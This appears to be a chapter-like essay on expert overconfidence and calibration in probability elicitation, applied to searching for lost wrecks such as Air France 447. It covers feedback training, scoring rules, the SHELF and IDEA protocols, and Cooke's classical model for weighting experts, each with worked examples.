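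Investigators could make the same mistake with a wreck if they spread the probability of its position only as widely as the wrecks of similar aircraft had scattered in the past. They would also need to allow for the possibility that they had chosen the wrong accidents for comparison. The uniform scenario served this purpose for Air France 447.

The form of the question also affects calibration. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, David Seaver and colleagues asked one group for fractiles and another for the probability that a quantity exceeded a given value. The share of surprises was 34% for the first group and 5% for the second, compared with an ideal of 2%. Soll and colleagues report earlier findings that people also do better when they assign probabilities to fixed ranges than when they produce a range themselves. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*,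 people are badly overconfident about ranges they produce but fairly well calibrated when they evaluate somebody else's.

This favours the way search planners usually work, since a grid of cells is a fixed set of ranges. An oceanographer asked to draw a 95% zone may draw it too small, but might give a sensible probability for a zone a colleague has drawn. Supplying the ranges doesn't guarantee good estimates, though. Pitz found overconfidence even when he supplied the value, and the planners in Hill's missing-hunter experiment gave more total probability to possibilities when Hill listed them separately.

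### Feedback, training and correction

After poor results from their first groups, Alpert and Raiffa showed later participants how they had done and told them to spread their extreme fractiles. This reduced surprises from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in another. In a German study, surprises fell from 39% to 12% over four sessions with extensive feedback. Surprises were also less common when the interviewer asked for the quartiles before the extremes, at 8% instead of 16%. But when experimenters urged people to check that their middle range held half the probability, most of those who changed it made it narrower.

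A *scoring rule* gives people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose an analyst believes a statement to degree q and reports p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. The expected penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. The analyst does best by being honest. Peterson found that most people's scores improved after a practice session with this kind of feedback, and the result held for intelligence analysts as well as students.

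Calibration training may not carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Experience alone does not correct miscalibration either. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, found that finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, but not enough. According to figures quoted by Benefits Canada, the ranges widened by about 7.5 percentage points and needed to widen by another 23.1. Among the forecasters studied by Merkle and Schreiber, ranges widened after misses and narrowed after hits, and the group as a whole showed no sign of learning in 20 years.

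The time horizon may explain part of the difference between financial and weather forecasters. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, professional economic forecasters judge their own uncertainty well over short periods but not beyond a year. Coast Guard officers, who often find out within days where a drifting boat was, can learn more easily than analysts who may see only one missing airliner in a career.

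An analyst can instead correct the expert's answers afterwards. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes writing down an intuitive range and multiplying its width by 1.5, on a logarithmic scale if the quantity must be positive. The factor is based on Alpert and Raiffa's finding that ranges meant to contain the truth half the time did so only a third of the time. On a bell curve, a range that covers 50% is 0.67/0.43, or 1.56, times as wide as one that covers 33%. The oceanographer's first range of 45 to 80 km would become 39 to 92 km, close to the range that feedback produced. The method fails if the expert has already widened the range to allow for overconfidence.

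Correcting each cell's probability separately can also produce a map whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three cells, and past records show that events this analyst rates at those levels happen 55%, 25% and 15% of the time. The corrected probabilities add up to 0.95. Rescaling them gives 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16, which no longer match the records. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore preferred to train experts rather than correct their answers.

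### SHELF, IDEA and the classical model

A team that consults several experts has to decide whether they should talk to each other and who should produce the final distribution. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan and Oakley developed, uses discussion. The experts study a common file of evidence, and each privately states limits, a median and quartiles. A facilitator shows them the curves fitted to these judgments, and they argue about the differences. The facilitator then asks them to agree on one distribution that describes what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal view.

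In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts give their final answers privately. Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a degree of confidence that the range contains the true value. The experts see one another's answers without names, discuss them and answer again. Because they choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator adjusts the ranges to a common level before averaging the second-round answers. The usual rule for converting a 70% range to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, or 1.29. A best guess of 60 km with a 70% range of 40 to 90 km therefore gets a 90% range of 34 to 99 km. For a bell curve the correct multiplier is 1.59, so the rule leaves the ranges somewhat too narrow.

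In SHELF, the group can consider arguments that no formula could weigh, but a confident speaker may sway it. IDEA limits that influence but relies on a mechanical average. According to Healthcare Economist's summary of an article by O'Hagan, the older Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, also ends with separate distributions that need a pooling rule. The summary adds that asking about related quantities one at a time can miss their joint distribution, which the analyst needs.

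Roger Cooke's *classical model* differs from both procedures by testing the experts. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps ten test questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. The expert states a 5% point, a median and a 95% point for each. These divide the possible values into four ranges that should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄, the analyst computes

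2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large. It is approximated using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing.

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to travel. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over an overall range wide enough to include all the experts' answers. This score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four ranges, where p is the expert's probability for each range (0.05 or 0.45) and r is the fraction of the overall range it covers.

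Suppose experts A and B each answer ten questions with known true values. The numbers of true values falling in the four ranges are 0, 5, 4 and 1 for A, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 for B. Their calibration scores are 0.68 and 0.002. On a drift question with a background range of 0 to 200 km, A's three points are 30, 60 and 120 km and B's are 50, 60 and 70 km, which gives information scores of 0.52 for A and 1.77 for B. If these scores are typical of their answers, multiplying calibration by information gives 0.35 for A and 0.003 for B, so A gets 99% of the weight. B's narrower ranges don't make up for missing six of the ten true values. The model usually also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a very low cutoff, and then averages the remaining distributions.

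### Do test scores pick better experts?

The obvious alternative to weighting experts by performance is to weight them equally, as in the Mattson consensus. Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two methods in a review of 33 professional studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. When they scored the results on the original test questions, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in all but one study.

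Critics objected that the test was unfair because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those same questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, scored the results on the other 20%, and averaged over the possible splits. Performance weighting still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of it scoring better in 26 or more would be about 0.001.

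On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated, a trade-off that the combined score does not show. A planner short of ship time might accept the poorer calibration, since a narrow distribution concentrates the search, but one deciding which parts of the sea to exclude would have more reason to prefer the wider, equally weighted distribution.

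Ten questions also give a rough measure of an individual expert's calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right, and a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of getting three or more wrong. The review supports testing experts as a policy across many panels, but any one panel can still give most of the weight to the wrong person.

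### Subjective but scientific

In a 2019 article summarized by Healthcare Economist, O'Hagan argued that expert knowledge can be "subjective but scientific". He held that judgment enters every scientific investigation, and that analysts make it scientific by following a recognized procedure that guards against known biases and by recording the evidence behind each answer. O'Hagan also co-wrote *The Role of Expert Judgement in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2018), which was meant to advise frequentists as well as Bayesians (Brownstein and colleagues, 2019).

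A classical statistician can accept most of this but argue that analysts who trust an expert because 90% of the expert's past ranges contained the true value are relying on a frequency. They treat the expert as an instrument, like a sonar they have towed past test objects. Following SHELF does not by itself give such support, since a group can follow it carefully and still be wrong. This argument works well for Cooke's model, but it leaves the classical statistician with little to say about experts for whom nobody has suitable test questions. A classical statistician who makes it also concedes that a tested opinion may be worth using.

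Newer research aims to make elicitation easier to use with ordinary Bayesian software. In one approach, experts answer questions about things they can observe, such as where a buoy would be after a day, and software computes which prior on the model's hidden parameters would imply those answers. Although research on elicitation goes back to the 1960s, most analysts still don't use it. A reviewer on PREreview suggests that one philosophical obstacle is that scientists want to stay "objective" and so prefer priors that seem to contain no information.

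Researchers have also begun to test language models as they test people. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) designed a comparison in which people and models each give a full probability distribution. It measures certainty by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the possible values from the centre. If real drifts differed from their centre by 20 km on average and a model's distribution implied 10 km, the model would be overconfident. A search team that consulted several models would also need to know how much their errors overlap, because models trained on much the same text may be more like one expert asked repeatedly than a panel.

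### From many questions to one wreck

The experiments give a search team good reason to expect its experts' ranges to be too narrow, but how much harm this does depends on the decision. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts in which the experts were 53% confident and right 23% of the time. In the earlier ten-cell search, an analyst who gave a favourite cell a probability of 0.55 did better than the minimax plan if the object was in that cell more than 23% of the time. An analyst as overconfident as those economists would do about as well as the minimax plan.

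Overconfidence is more dangerous when it affects several inputs to an analysis. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this concern about a study of nuclear reactor safety that used 5% and 95% limits at each level of its analysis. If every input's distribution is too narrow, the overconfidence doesn't cancel out when they are combined. For example, if an oceanographer states the error in each day's drift at two thirds of its true size, the error calculated for five days will also be two thirds of its true size.

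A search team can sometimes test its experts on questions close to its own problem. In June 2010 BEA tracked eight drifting buoys near the place where Flight 447 disappeared. Before seeing the tracks, each oceanographer could have stated a 90% range for every buoy's position after five days, and BEA could have learned within a week whose ranges were too narrow. This would have tested the relevant skill, although the eight results would not have been independent because the buoys were in the same current.

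That dependence affects whether an expert should expect to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on when a coherent Bayesian should expect calibration. A Bayesian who learns each result before making the next judgment should always expect it. Without such feedback, the Bayesian should expect it for a set of similar events only if the events are independent. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.7 to a northward current, and ten statements about debris are all true if the current ran north and all false otherwise. The analyst should give each statement a probability of 0.7, but either all ten will be true or none will. Most judgments about a single wreck depend on one another in this way.

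Some inputs, such as the Air France team's discount on the surface search or the weights of the *Scorpion* scenarios, have no obvious test questions. An analyst could test the people who supplied these numbers on the causes of past accidents or the results of past searches, but would then have to judge whether skill at those questions carries over to the new question.
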